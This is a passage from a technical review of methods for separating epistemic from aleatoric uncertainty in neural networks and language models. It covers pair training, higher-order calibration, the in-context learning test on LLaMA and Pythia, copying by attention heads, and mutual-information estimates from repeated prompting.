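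| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Single network | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.521 |

On the original task, the ensemble and the pair-trained SNGP network both classified 94.9% of the images correctly. The ensemble predicted about a quarter of its actual error, while the SNGP network's prediction was nearly exact.

In the harder task, Johnson and colleagues added aleatoric uncertainty by splitting each class into three arbitrary subclasses and drawing the subclass at random. They also rearranged the pixels in the centre of every image in the same way, which adds only epistemic uncertainty because the rearrangement is reversible and removes no information. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled, but its predicted error stayed at 0.014. Networks with the same design can all miss the same pattern, and their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge. In a simpler demonstration, the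 probability of a yes-or-no answer oscillated too fast for small networks to fit, and an ensemble of them confidently predicted a wrong curve.

The advantage of pair training was smaller when only one of the two changes applied. With extra classes alone, the ensemble's calibration error was 0.020, compared with 0.010 and 0.009 for the pair-trained networks. With scrambled pixels alone, the single network (0.051) did slightly better than the pair-trained ResNet (0.056) but worse than the pair-trained SNGP network (0.029). Scrambling makes most of the uncertainty epistemic, so a method that counts all of it as epistemic is nearly right. These variants had one training run each, compared with eight for the results in the table, so small differences mean little.

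### Statements about the digits of π

For the language task, Johnson and colleagues wrote a small grammar that produces true statements about a digit, such as "That's an even number", in varying styles. They trained a transformer with 19 million parameters from scratch on questions about the digits of π, each followed by two independently drawn statements. Early digits appeared far more often than late ones, so the model learned the early digits and had to guess the rest. They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits and checked all 360,000 against the grammar.

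The confidence ratio C compares an answer's probability before and after the model sees that answer, and in theory at most a fraction 1 − C of the answers are false. When Johnson and colleagues grouped the statements by C, the rate of false ones was generally slightly below 1 − C. The match was close partly because the bound is nearly exact for questions about π. The model's second statement about an unlearned digit almost always agreed with its first, even though the first was a guess. Most of the increase in probability was in the words that stated a fact, and the probability of stylistic openings such as "Sure, that's" changed little. So the dependence between the two answers was mostly limited to what the model didn't know.

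C was also good at filtering out false statements. When each method kept the same share of statements, selecting those with C closest to 1 let through a similar or smaller proportion of false ones compared with selecting by total probability or by average probability per word. It also did at least as well as grouping 10 or 120 sampled statements by meaning and trusting the largest groups. Using C only required scoring each statement twice, while grouping needed a table of which statements mean the same thing.

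The main failure was that C sometimes exceeded 1. Statements with C between 1 and 2 were usually true. In rare cases C reached 10,000 or more, and most of those statements were false. For example, the model had learned that digit 236 is 8, but it once produced the claim that the digit's name has eight letters. It gave this claim a probability of about 1 in 8,000 without the claim in the input and about 1 in 115 million with it, so C was about 15,000. The model predicted a correct answer in the second case instead of treating the false claim as an expert's answer.

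The training data contained only true statements, so the model had no examples of how to respond to a false one. Self-conditioning has this weakness in general, because a model's own mistakes may be unlike anything the true process would produce. In this experiment, most of these mistakes had a very low probability and a very large C, so a rule that rejected values of C far from 1 in either direction caught them. A rule that rejected only low values did badly at strict settings, because it kept mostly these outliers.

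### Crossing a frozen lake

The third task is the frozen lake, in which the experts always know where the ice is unsafe but the model sees this only half the time. The lake is a three-by-three grid with one unsafe square, and it lies on the way to a goal. Cutting across the middle earns 20 points and walking around the lake earns 19, so experts have a slight reason to take the shortcut when they can. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to imitate pairs of expert paths.

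Ordinary imitation fails here because the model learns that experts often cross the lake, but not how they decide when to cross. If the unsafe square is hidden, the model crosses at random. The probability it assigns to crossing doesn't reveal the danger, since it would be the same if every crossing were safe and experts varied their routes.

Pair training reveals the difference because both paths in a pair are for the same lake. The squares on the first path must be safe, so after seeing a crossing, the model gives the same crossing a higher probability for the second path, and C falls. As a rough example, suppose each of the nine squares is equally likely to be unsafe, and experts take a particular three-square crossing equally often whenever it is safe. The crossing is safe in six cases out of nine, which gives a C of 0.67. A route around the lake is always safe, so seeing one changes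 the prediction much less. When the model can see the unsafe square, an expert's path gives it no new information about safety, and C stays near 1 even for crossings.

Johnson and colleagues accepted only paths with C within 0.05 of 1. When the unsafe square was hidden, both rejection sampling and top-1 search over 6,400 sampled paths kept only routes around the lake. When it was visible, both methods allowed safe crossings but sometimes rejected safe paths. The experiment was a proof of concept illustrated with individual paths, and Johnson and colleagues report no failure rate.

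The procedure finds information that the expert had and the model didn't, without anyone having to specify what it is. But whoever collects the data must record both demonstrations under the same conditions, including any that the model will never observe.

### What further answers add

Pairs determine the mean and variance of the true probability within a group of inputs that the model treats alike, but very different groups can have the same mean and variance. The unknown-bias model's coins land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Suppose that in another group, 39% of the coins have two heads and the other 61% land heads 18% of the time. In both groups, a pair of tosses gives two heads 41% of the time and two tails 41% of the time, even though 39% of the coins in the second group can never land tails and every coin in the first can. A third toss distinguishes the groups, since three heads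 in a row occur 36.5% of the time in the first and 39.4% in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to k independent answers per question. When there are two possible answers, these k answers determine the averages of q, q², …, qᵏ within a group. As k grows, the tallies of answers show how the true probabilities are distributed within the group, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if it predicts this whole distribution correctly for every group.

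Such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the distributions it considers possible. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that this equals the average entropy of the true distributions in the group, whatever those distributions are. The rest of the prediction's entropy is epistemic and equals the average KL divergence between the true distributions and the prediction. For the unknown-bias model, the total is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. For the group with the two-headed coins, the total is also 1 bit, but 0.41 bits are aleatoric and 0.59 are epistemic. Pairs can't distinguish these groups, so no method based only on pairs can get both splits right.

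Pairs of answers are enough to estimate a different measure of randomness, the *Brier entropy*, which is 4q(1 − q) when only two answers are possible. Its average depends only on the averages of q and q², and is 0.36 in both groups. Someone who has only pairs can therefore still divide uncertainty into two parts meaningfully, as long as they measure it with Brier entropy rather than in bits.

More answers also shorten the interval for the true probability. With two answers, the 95% interval for the unknown-bias model had a half-width of 1.8. Ahdritz and colleagues replace the variance with the average of |q − p|ᵏ and get a half-width of

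(average of |q − p|ᵏ / β)^(1/k)

for even k, where β is again the accepted chance of error. With four answers and β = 0.05, the half-width is 0.85. It takes 14 answers to bring it below 0.5, the point at which the interval first excludes anything.

### Adjusting an existing model

A developer can achieve higher-order calibration without retraining the model. Ahdritz and colleagues give this procedure:

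1. Sort inputs into groups according to the model's ordinary predictions.
2. For a sample of questions in each group, collect k independent answers per question and tally them.
3. For any new input in the group, replace the model's single prediction with the whole collection of tallies.

As with the two doctors' labels, a group whose tallies are split between unanimous yes and unanimous no points to epistemic uncertainty, while mixed tallies point to aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the individual tallies, and the epistemic estimate is the entropy of all the answers pooled, minus that average.

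Small tallies make answers look less random than they are. With two tosses per coin, half the tallies for a fair coin show two identical results. The procedure therefore estimates 0.5 bits of aleatoric uncertainty instead of 1, and wrongly attributes the remaining 0.5 bits to ignorance. With ten tosses, the estimate is 0.92 bits.

Ahdritz and colleagues applied the procedure to a classifier trained on 45,000 CIFAR images with one label each. They used half of CIFAR-10H for the adjustment and half for testing, and sorted the images into 100 groups by the most probable label and its probability. The average error in estimated aleatoric uncertainty was 0.307 with two answers per image, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, so two answers gave no real advantage over it. This is consistent with the earlier results on the same images,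 because Johnson and colleagues trained networks on pairs and scored predicted squared errors, for which two answers are enough.

They also compared this adjustment with training directly on several answers, using FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. With four answers per face, the error was 0.139 after adjustment and 0.355 after direct training. The two methods group the faces differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but the adjustment was better at every number of answers above one. With all ten answers, its error was 0.041. The smallest errors on both datasets may be too low, because the "true" distributions are tallies of ten labels per face in FER+ and about 50 per item in the other dataset, and so understate randomness in the same way.

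The estimates also distinguished images in a way that made sense to people. Most of the images with the largest epistemic share showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people still recognised easily. Most of those with the largest aleatoric share were poor or ambiguous pictures on which the annotators disagreed. Collecting more images of the first kind could improve a model more than collecting more of the second.

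The amount of calibration data needed grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With L possible labels, there are Lᵏ sequences of k answers, and Ahdritz and colleagues give a sufficient number of calibration questions that grows at most in proportion to this. Ignoring the order of the answers leaves only k + 1 tallies for two labels, and 2,002 instead of 100,000 for ten labels and five answers. Even so, in the latter case their formula gives about 280,000 questions per group as sufficient for a calibration error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Their experiment on CIFAR-10H gave useful estimates with about 50 images per group, so the formula is very cautious. But tallies become useless for free text, where two people rarely write the same sentence. Pair training avoids this problem because a language model can score a second answer without listing all the alternatives.

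### Where repeated answers come from

The adjustment procedure makes the data requirement easier to meet, because only the calibration questions need several answers. A developer with a large dataset of single answers could keep it and pay annotators for several answers to each of a few thousand questions. Ahdritz and colleagues say it is an open question how best to divide a fixed budget between more questions and more answers per question.

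The source of the answers determines what the model's ignorance is measured against. If human annotators supply the answers, the true distribution is the spread of their opinions, so a mistake they all make counts as correct. The annotators should come from the same population as the people the model is meant to imitate. Johnson and colleagues note that the labels they used for early training differed somewhat from those in CIFAR-10H, probably because different people gave them at different times.

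When a small model is trained to imitate a large one (distillation), its epistemic uncertainty measures how far its predictions are from the large model's, not from the facts. If the large model gives a wrong answer high probability and the small model has learned to do the same, the small model's epistemic uncertainty will correctly be zero, because its predictions already match the large model's.

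Johnson and colleagues suggested collecting paired answers for fine-tuning large language models, the further training that adapts a general model to a task, and were optimistic that the method would scale up. But their largest model had only 85 million parameters, and nobody appears to have published a test on a large language model in 2025 or 2026, although one may exist under another name. In later work, Foglia and colleagues applied the method to measurements from a wind tunnel and an echo-free chamber, and *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to estimate and correct second-order calibration error in yes-or-no classifiers.

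### A forerunner that needs only one answer

Two years before pair training, Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (*ZigZag*, 2022) measured uncertainty by giving a network its own output as an extra input. Their method needs only one answer per question. They widen the network's first layer to accept an answer along with the question, and train the network to give the correct answer y both when the extra input is blank and when it contains y. They then run the trained network once with a blank to get a prediction y₀, and again with y₀ as the extra input to get y₁. The distance between y₀ and y₁ is the uncertainty estimate.

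If y₀ is correct, the input to the second run resembles the training data, and the network should return nearly the same answer. If y₀ is wrong, the input pairs the question and answer in a way unlike anything in the training data. Networks tend to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, so y₁ will probably differ from y₀.

Durasov and colleagues' method worked well on tasks with one right answer. In one test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and measured how often a picture of clothing got a higher uncertainty than a digit. The rate was 98.2% for their method, which runs one network twice, 98.4% for an ensemble of five networks, and 77.3% for an ordinary network's entropy. On a much harder test with photographs, the rates were 54%, 56% and 51%, all close to the 50% expected by chance.

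The method has no comparable justification when several answers are right. Suppose the network must predict a fair coin toss, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1. In training, the extra input is always either blank or the actual result of the toss. The correct prediction is 0.5, so feeding back even a perfect prediction gives the network an unfamiliar input. Durasov and colleagues attribute a high score to either an unfamiliar question or an unreliable answer, so the score combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Two of them later worked with Foglia and colleagues on the proof that training on one answer used twice can measure only total uncertainty.

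Even when a question has one right answer, the training objective doesn't guarantee a useful score. A network could satisfy its second half perfectly by copying whatever answer it received. Then y₁ would always equal y₀, and the estimated uncertainty would be zero for every question. The method works only because real networks don't learn to copy unfamiliar answers reliably, which is why Johnson and colleagues describe it as relying on the network's built-in tendencies instead of on calibration. Pair training penalizes copying, because the second answer is drawn independently and often differs from the first.

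## Repeating the prompt with a candidate answer inside it

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, proposed a test that, unlike pair training, needs neither repeated answers nor further training. They call it the *in-context learning test*, after language models' ability to pick up new information from a prompt without changing their weights. The test applies to single *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time.

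### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and list its k most probable next tokens. These are the candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a longer text consisting of the prompt, the candidate, a separator and the prompt again. The separator is the special token that marked the start of a new document during training.
3. Run the model on each of these texts and compute the entropy of its next prediction.
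4. Take the lowest of these entropies as the score. A low score suggests epistemic uncertainty.

Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate the steps with invented probabilities for the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in". The model starts with 0.4 on Sweden, 0.4 on Norway and 0.2 on Europe, an entropy of 1.52 bits. When the first copy of the prompt is completed with "Sweden", the probability of Sweden after the second copy rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.57 bits. Completing the first copy with "Norway" raises Norway to 0.9 in the same way. With "Europe", the probabilities barely change and the entropy is 1.57 bits. The score is the lowest of these entropies, 0.57 bits.

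If a sentence has only one right ending, all reliable documents that include it will end it the same way, so a model that can't predict the ending should copy the one given in the prompt. When many endings are possible, the ending in one document is weak evidence of the ending in another. After reading "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", for example, a model should still predict that other documents might mention cities or lakes instead. This works only if the model can distinguish sentences with one right ending from those with many, even when it can't predict the ending itself.

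The coin example shows that the minimum entropy is only meaningful for comparing prompts that had similar entropy to begin with. After one head, the unknown-bias model gives heads a probability of 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.68 bits, while the fair-coin model stays at 1 bit, so the score ranks these two correctly. But if a coin is known to land heads 90% of the time, its model has an entropy of 0.47 bits both before and after the toss. That is lower than the unknown-bias model's score, even though there is nothing left to learn about the coin's bias. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the score only on prompts with similar initial entropy.

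### A synthetic test

Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small transformer, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions to test whether a transformer can learn to copy selectively. Each question was a string of bits. The first bit gave the question's type, the rest identified the question, and the answer was one additional bit. They drew the answer to each "epistemic" question at random once and kept it fixed, but drew a new answer to each "aleatoric" question every time it appeared. The training prompts contained several solved questions, sometimes including the one to be answered.

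In the examples shown, the trained model began with roughly even odds on both answers for epistemic and aleatoric questions alike. When the prompt also included a copy of the question with an answer, the model moved strongly toward that answer on epistemic questions, copying wrong answers as readily as right ones. Its predictions on aleatoric questions did not change.

Copying the wrong answers was to be expected, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a wrong one from a right one, and in its training data the supplied answer to such a question had always been correct. The test can therefore show where a model is ignorant, but not which candidate is true.

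However, the experiment is a favourable case. When a question appeared twice in a training prompt, its two answers were two draws from the true process, so the model was effectively trained on pairs of answers. The first bit also indicated the type of question. Ordinary text has no such bit and rarely contains the same question twice in a row.

### Labelling real text with a larger model

For real text, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model from the same family in place of the unknown true distribution. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is nearly certain, the answer was evidently knowable, and they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer's doctorate, for instance, LLaMA 7B hesitated over his supervisor's first name, with Max, Arnold and Albert as its top three guesses, while LLaMA 30B was far less uncertain.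 (LLaMA is a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and the numbers are billions of parameters.)

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a classifier could do well using only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. They labeled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and "aleatoric-like" if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discarded everything in between, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. They also balanced the two classes, overall and among tokens that followed the same word, because some words and punctuation marks are nearly always followed by high entropy.

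These labels can be wrong in several ways:

- If both models are ignorant, the label is aleatoric-like even though the answer is a plain fact.
- If the large model has memorised a passage, it will be certain of words that could easily have been different, and the label will be epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues reduced this risk by using Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended.
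- The large model may be certain and mistaken, which its entropy can't reveal.

Some of the test's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. One prompt gives the birth date of a man named Anastas Ngjela and breaks off partway through what looks like his date of death. LLaMA 30B was unsure how to continue, so the label was aleatoric-like, even though a person has only one date of death. The test was then marked wrong for indicating ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that failures were common where the large model lacked knowledge.

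They also tried to avoid using the large model by writing prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Stockholm is located in" was meant to have one answer, and "Sweden is home to" was meant to have many. They couldn't make the prompts varied enough, and the models didn't behave as expected on the ones they wrote. The results below therefore measure how well the test predicts a larger model's confidence, which is only a stand-in for what the smaller model doesn't know.

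### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen epistemic token gets a lower score than a randomly chosen aleatoric-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All results are for Wikipedia text. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, also released in 2023.

| Small model | Large model | Small model's entropy (bits) | AUC, entropy alone | AUC, in-context learning test |
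|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3–4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3–4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

For LLaMA 7B, the test clearly provides information that entropy does not, but an AUC of 0.7 is modest. With the best cut-off, the test classified about two thirds of the tokens correctly, compared with half for random guessing.

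The lower figure for LLaMA 30B matters more for anyone hoping to use the method on stronger models. Copying by larger models may be less informative, or the few tokens on which a 65B model is certain and a 30B model isn't may be unusual. A test on one pair of models in one entropy band can't show which explanation is right, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer models.

The choice of candidates made little difference. In a separate set of runs, the standard test scored 0.68, using only the most probable candidate scored 0.65, and using the top 20 scored 0.68. Replacing the candidates with ten random tokens still gave 0.61. If entropy alone scores about 0.56, the random tokens preserved about two fifths of the improvement over it. A random token is no evidence about Swedish lakes, so the test must partly detect how readily the model copies anything at that point in a text. Ahdritz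 and colleagues took the same results as a reason to use the minimum entropy, which ignores what the candidate was, rather than a measure such as mutual information.

### The separator and the Pythia failure

What stood between the two copies of the prompt mattered much more. These are the scores for LLaMA 7B with labels from LLaMA 30B:

| Between the two copies | AUC |
|---|---|
| Document-start token | 0.68 |
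| Document-end and document-start tokens | 0.67 |
| Document-end token only | 0.62 |
| Nothing | 0.56 |

(The same models and entropy band gave 0.71 in the main results, so differences of two or three hundredths mean little.)

Ahdritz and colleagues attribute the effect to training, in which developers save computation by packing several independent documents into one input, with a special token between them. The separator in the test imitates this, so the first copy of the prompt looks like a document from another source. Without the separator, both copies belong to the same document, and a text that has begun to repeat itself will probably continue to, whatever the subject. In terms of the coin example, the separator makes the candidate look more like a fresh draw from the true process.

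It can't do this completely. Documents that share an input are usually unrelated, so the model has few chances in training to learn what one document's answer implies about another's. When two documents do open with the same words, one may be a copy of the other, and the model is then right to predict an exact repeat, even of a sentence that could have ended in many ways.

Pythia models repeated whatever was in the context regardless of the prompt, so a low entropy carried almost no information. On a second dataset, the Pile, which EleutherAI had used to train them, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.61, about the same as entropy alone. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the separator is the cause here too, because LLaMA has distinct tokens for the start and end of a document, while Pythia has only one for the end. But LLaMA with only the end token still scored 0.62, so the separator is unlikely to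 be the whole explanation. The Pythia models tested were also much smaller than LLaMA 7B, which may matter too.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide some evidence on that point. They gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether each model answered from memory or copied the false answer from the prompt. Larger models copied less. Seventeen of the 31 also answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more, which supports the idea that models copy less when they know the answer firmly. The largest model in the study, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern.

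Their other results are less encouraging for a test that relies on copying, because a cut-off chosen for one model and prompt format would probably not suit another. Changing only the wording of the question shifted a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated prose after the false statement raised copying by Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%, but similar filler reduced copying by some newer models. Training after the initial phase made Qwen3 models copy more and one group of Ministral models copy less.

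A model can also copy an answer from the prompt when it already knew the correct one. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) examined questions that three newer models, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly on their own. When misleading context led them to a wrong answer, their uncertainty often stayed low. The in-context learning test would count such a case as ignorance if the model had been uncertain at first.

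### The attention heads that do the copying

Research on the internals of language models helps explain why they copy so freely. *Attention heads* are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes one type, the *induction head*, as a central copying mechanism. If token A appeared earlier and was followed by B, then when A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. A repeated prompt is well suited to triggering this mechanism because it ends with the same token that came before the candidate.

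Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have two kinds of induction head. *Token induction heads* copy one token at a time. *Concept induction heads* copy the meaning of whole words and are essential for tasks such as translating a list. When they disabled 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Token heads work just as well on meaningless strings, so what they contribute probably depends little on whether a question has one answer. That would fit the score of 0.61 with random candidates. An obvious experiment is to rerun the in-context learning test with the token heads disabled, but nobody seems to have published it.

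Another mechanism directly affects the quantity that the test measures. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons*, which make a model's prediction more or less spread out while hardly changing the order of the candidates. They showed GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. Entropy fell sharply on the second pass, as expected, but these neurons limited the drop. Holding a single one at its earlier average level reduced entropy by up to another 70%. Its activity dropped when they disabled induction heads, so the copying itself seems to trigger this limit on the fall in entropy.

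In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested such neurons on prompts much like those in the in-context learning test, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Disabling 12 entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5 made it copy slightly more. Of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory, 2.5% changed to the answer given in the context, compared with 0.3% after disabling random neurons. The effect is small but in the same direction. The minimum entropy depends partly on a general tendency to avoid copying repeated text, which differs between models and does not necessarily reflect what they know.

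### What a probe finds in the same model

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to read the distinction directly from the small model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the label obtained from the large model. The large model is no longer needed once the probes are trained.

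Linear probes for LLaMA 7B reached an AUC of 0.94 with labels from the 30B model and 0.93 with labels from the 65B model, on the same kind of task as the in-context learning test, with the intermediate cases removed. When Ahdritz and colleagues restored those cases, the AUC with the 65B labels fell to between 0.80 and 0.83. The fair comparison for the in-context learning test's 0.7 is therefore with 0.94 and 0.93, although the probes had the advantage of labelled examples.

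A probe might succeed by recognising kinds of text, such as dates and surnames, without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues made this harder by balancing the classes for each preceding token, and a classifier that received only that token did little better than chance (0.54). Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on other kinds of text, with AUCs of about 0.8 on computer code and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum. These results are good evidence against the crudest shortcuts. But a model could still represent that a specific fact belongs at a given point without representing whether it knows the fact, and within a narrow entropy band, the first representation might be enough to predict the label.

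A linear probe on Pythia 1.4B reached 0.87, while the in-context learning test was close to chance on Pythia models of every size. The 1.4B model's activations contained information that separates the two kinds of token, but its copying didn't reflect it. So a model that copies indiscriminately may still have an internal trace of the difference between a missing fact and a free choice. Even for LLaMA 7B, copying revealed only part of what a probe could find.

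Neither method was ready for practical use. Tokens on which the small model is unsure and the large one is certain are rare in ordinary text, and balanced test sets don't reflect this. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network to estimate the large model's entropy on unbalanced text, 70% of its predictions of entropy below 1 bit were correct, but it found only 14% of the tokens that were below 1 bit.

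Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, also look inside the model, using prompts that contain several worked examples. They select the 20 attention heads that contribute most to the task, add their combined activations back into an intermediate layer, and treat the entropy of the resulting prediction as aleatoric. They count the rest of the original entropy as epistemic. These heads encode which task the prompt sets. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that heads of this type are mostly distinct from induction heads, with no overlap in seven of twelve models.

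Chung and colleagues tested their estimate on multiple-choice questions with two correct options, varying the share of worked examples that also had two. For Llama 2 7B, the estimate's correlation with that share was 0.64, compared with 0.51 for ordinary entropy. For the 70B model, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.21. The comparison didn't include the in-context learning test, so it remains unknown which approach would do better on the same prompts.

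## Measuring the dependence between successive answers

The in-context learning test keeps only the lowest entropy among several repeated prompts, so it can misjudge questions that initially differed in entropy. A related method uses every prediction the model makes with an answer in its prompt. It combines these predictions into a joint prediction for two successive answers and computes the mutual information between the answers. If the prediction is the same whichever answer is in the prompt, the mutual information is zero, regardless of the entropy.

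Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 for short answers in ordinary language. It is also called iterative prompting, because the model's earlier answers go into later prompts. Sharma and David (2025) give its formulas in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, where they adapt it to computer programs. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) note in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that the method assumes aleatoric uncertainty shows up as insensitivity to context.

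### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to the question x and record the probability p(y|x) of each.
2. Put each sampled answer into the prompt in turn, and compute the probability of every sampled answer given that prompt.
3. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and add up the probabilities within each group.
4. Build the joint distribution over pairs of groups and compute its mutual information.

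Without step 3, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as different answers. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues grouped answers by how many words they shared. Other researchers use a second model to check whether two answers imply each other.

For groups a and b, the first two quantities are

P(a) = (1/Z) × sum of p(y|x) over the answers y in a

P(b|a) = (1/Z_a) × sum of p(y|a,x) over the answers y in b

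Z and Z_a are the totals over all sampled answers, so dividing by them makes each distribution add up to 1. This treats any answer missing from the sample as impossible. A prompt can contain only one wording, so one answer must represent all of group a. An answer that appears twice in the sample should be counted only once in the sums, because its probability already reflects how often the model gives it.

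The joint distribution is J(a,b) = P(a) × P(b|a). To see what it would look like without dependence, we also need the average prediction for the second answer:

M(b) = Σ P(a) P(b|a), summed over all groups a

If the two answers were independent, J(a,b) would equal P(a) × M(b). The mutual information measures the departure from this:

I = Σ J(a,b) ln [(J(a,b) + γ1) / (P(a) M(b) + γ2)], summed over all pairs of groups

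When the constants γ1 and γ2 are both zero, I is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. *MINE* (2018), a paper on estimating mutual information with neural networks, states that this is equivalent to defining mutual information as a reduction in entropy.

The formula uses M(b) for the second answer instead of P(b). This matters when merely lengthening the prompt changes the prediction. Suppose inserting any answer makes a model favour "Paris" a little more. M then differs from P, but I stays at zero because the change does not depend on which answer is inserted.

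The constants γ1 and γ2 are small positive numbers that prevent division by zero, which could otherwise happen when an answer's probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The constants also limit the influence of rare pairs. If J is 0.001 and the product is 0.00001, the ratio is 100, but adding 0.01 to both reduces it to 1.1. The ratios for common pairs hardly change. Setting γ2 above γ1 would lower every term and so bias the estimate downwards. Sharma and David set both constants to zero in their worked examples.

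For the unknown-bias model, whose coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, P and M are 0.5 for each side. The joint distribution gives 0.41 to each matching pair and 0.09 to each mixed pair, so

I = 0.82 × ln(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × ln(0.09/0.25) = 0.222 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so 0.2218 nats is the 0.32 bits found earlier. Constants of 0.01 would lower the result only to 0.2213. The fair-coin model scores zero, and so does a model of a coin known to land heads 90% of the time.

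### Why dependence counts against the model

If answers to a repeated question are independent, the true probability of a pair is q(y1|x) × q(y2|x). Any dependence in the model's joint prediction is therefore an error, and the mutual information is a lower bound on the size of that error.

To show this, write p1 and p2 for the model's marginals, its distributions for the first and second answer taken separately. The divergence of the model's joint prediction from the truth is

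D = Σ p(y1,y2|x) ln [p(y1,y2|x) / (q(y1|x) q(y2|x))]

Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by p1(y1) p2(y2) splits this into three parts:

D = I + KL(p1‖q) + KL(p2‖q)

Since a KL divergence is never negative, D is at least I.

The result holds for every possible q, so it applies to a single question and does not require the model to be calibrated. But the guarantees of pair training hold only on average over inputs the model treats alike. The non-identifiability proof relied on a perfect fit, which is possible for any single prediction p. Assuming independence rules out a perfect fit for any joint prediction in which the answers are dependent.

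However, the bound applies to the prediction for the pair, and the prediction for one answer may still be correct. If the unknown-bias model's coin lands heads 90% of the time, D is 1.24 nats, with 0.22 from the dependence and 0.51 from each of the two marginals. If the coin is fair, both marginals are right, so D is 0.22 nats and comes entirely from the dependence.

D also measures divergence in the direction KL(q‖p), the opposite of the one used to define epistemic uncertainty. D is infinite whenever the model gives some probability to an answer that the true process never gives. For a question with one right answer, that happens as soon as the model has any doubt, so we can infer very little about the size of D from a finite I.

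The argument also assumes that the model treats the first answer as a fresh draw and not, say, as the start of a list.

### How much one answer can reveal

I also has an upper limit if the model's predictions are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of answers does not depend on their order. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a model that could continue such a sequence indefinitely behaves as if there were some unknown quantity θ, and all answers were independent once θ is fixed. For the unknown-bias model, θ is the coin's bias.

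We can calculate the information that θ and the first answer Y1 together carry about the second answer Y2 in two ways. Starting with θ gives

I(Y2; θ,Y1) = I(Y2;θ) + I(Y2;Y1|θ) = I(Y2;θ)

because Y1 has nothing to add once θ is known. Starting with Y1 gives

I(Y2; θ,Y1) = I(Y2;Y1) + I(Y2;θ|Y1)

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y2;Y1) is at most I(Y2;θ). One answer therefore gives no more information about the next than the unknown θ does. Because mutual information is symmetric, I(Y2;θ) is also the information that one answer gives about θ.

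*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) describes the information between an answer and θ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the unknown-bias model, this information is 0.368 nats, which equals the 0.53 bits found earlier. The survey also cites Wimmer and colleagues, who argue that such a measure captures conflict between the candidate values of θ better than it captures ignorance.

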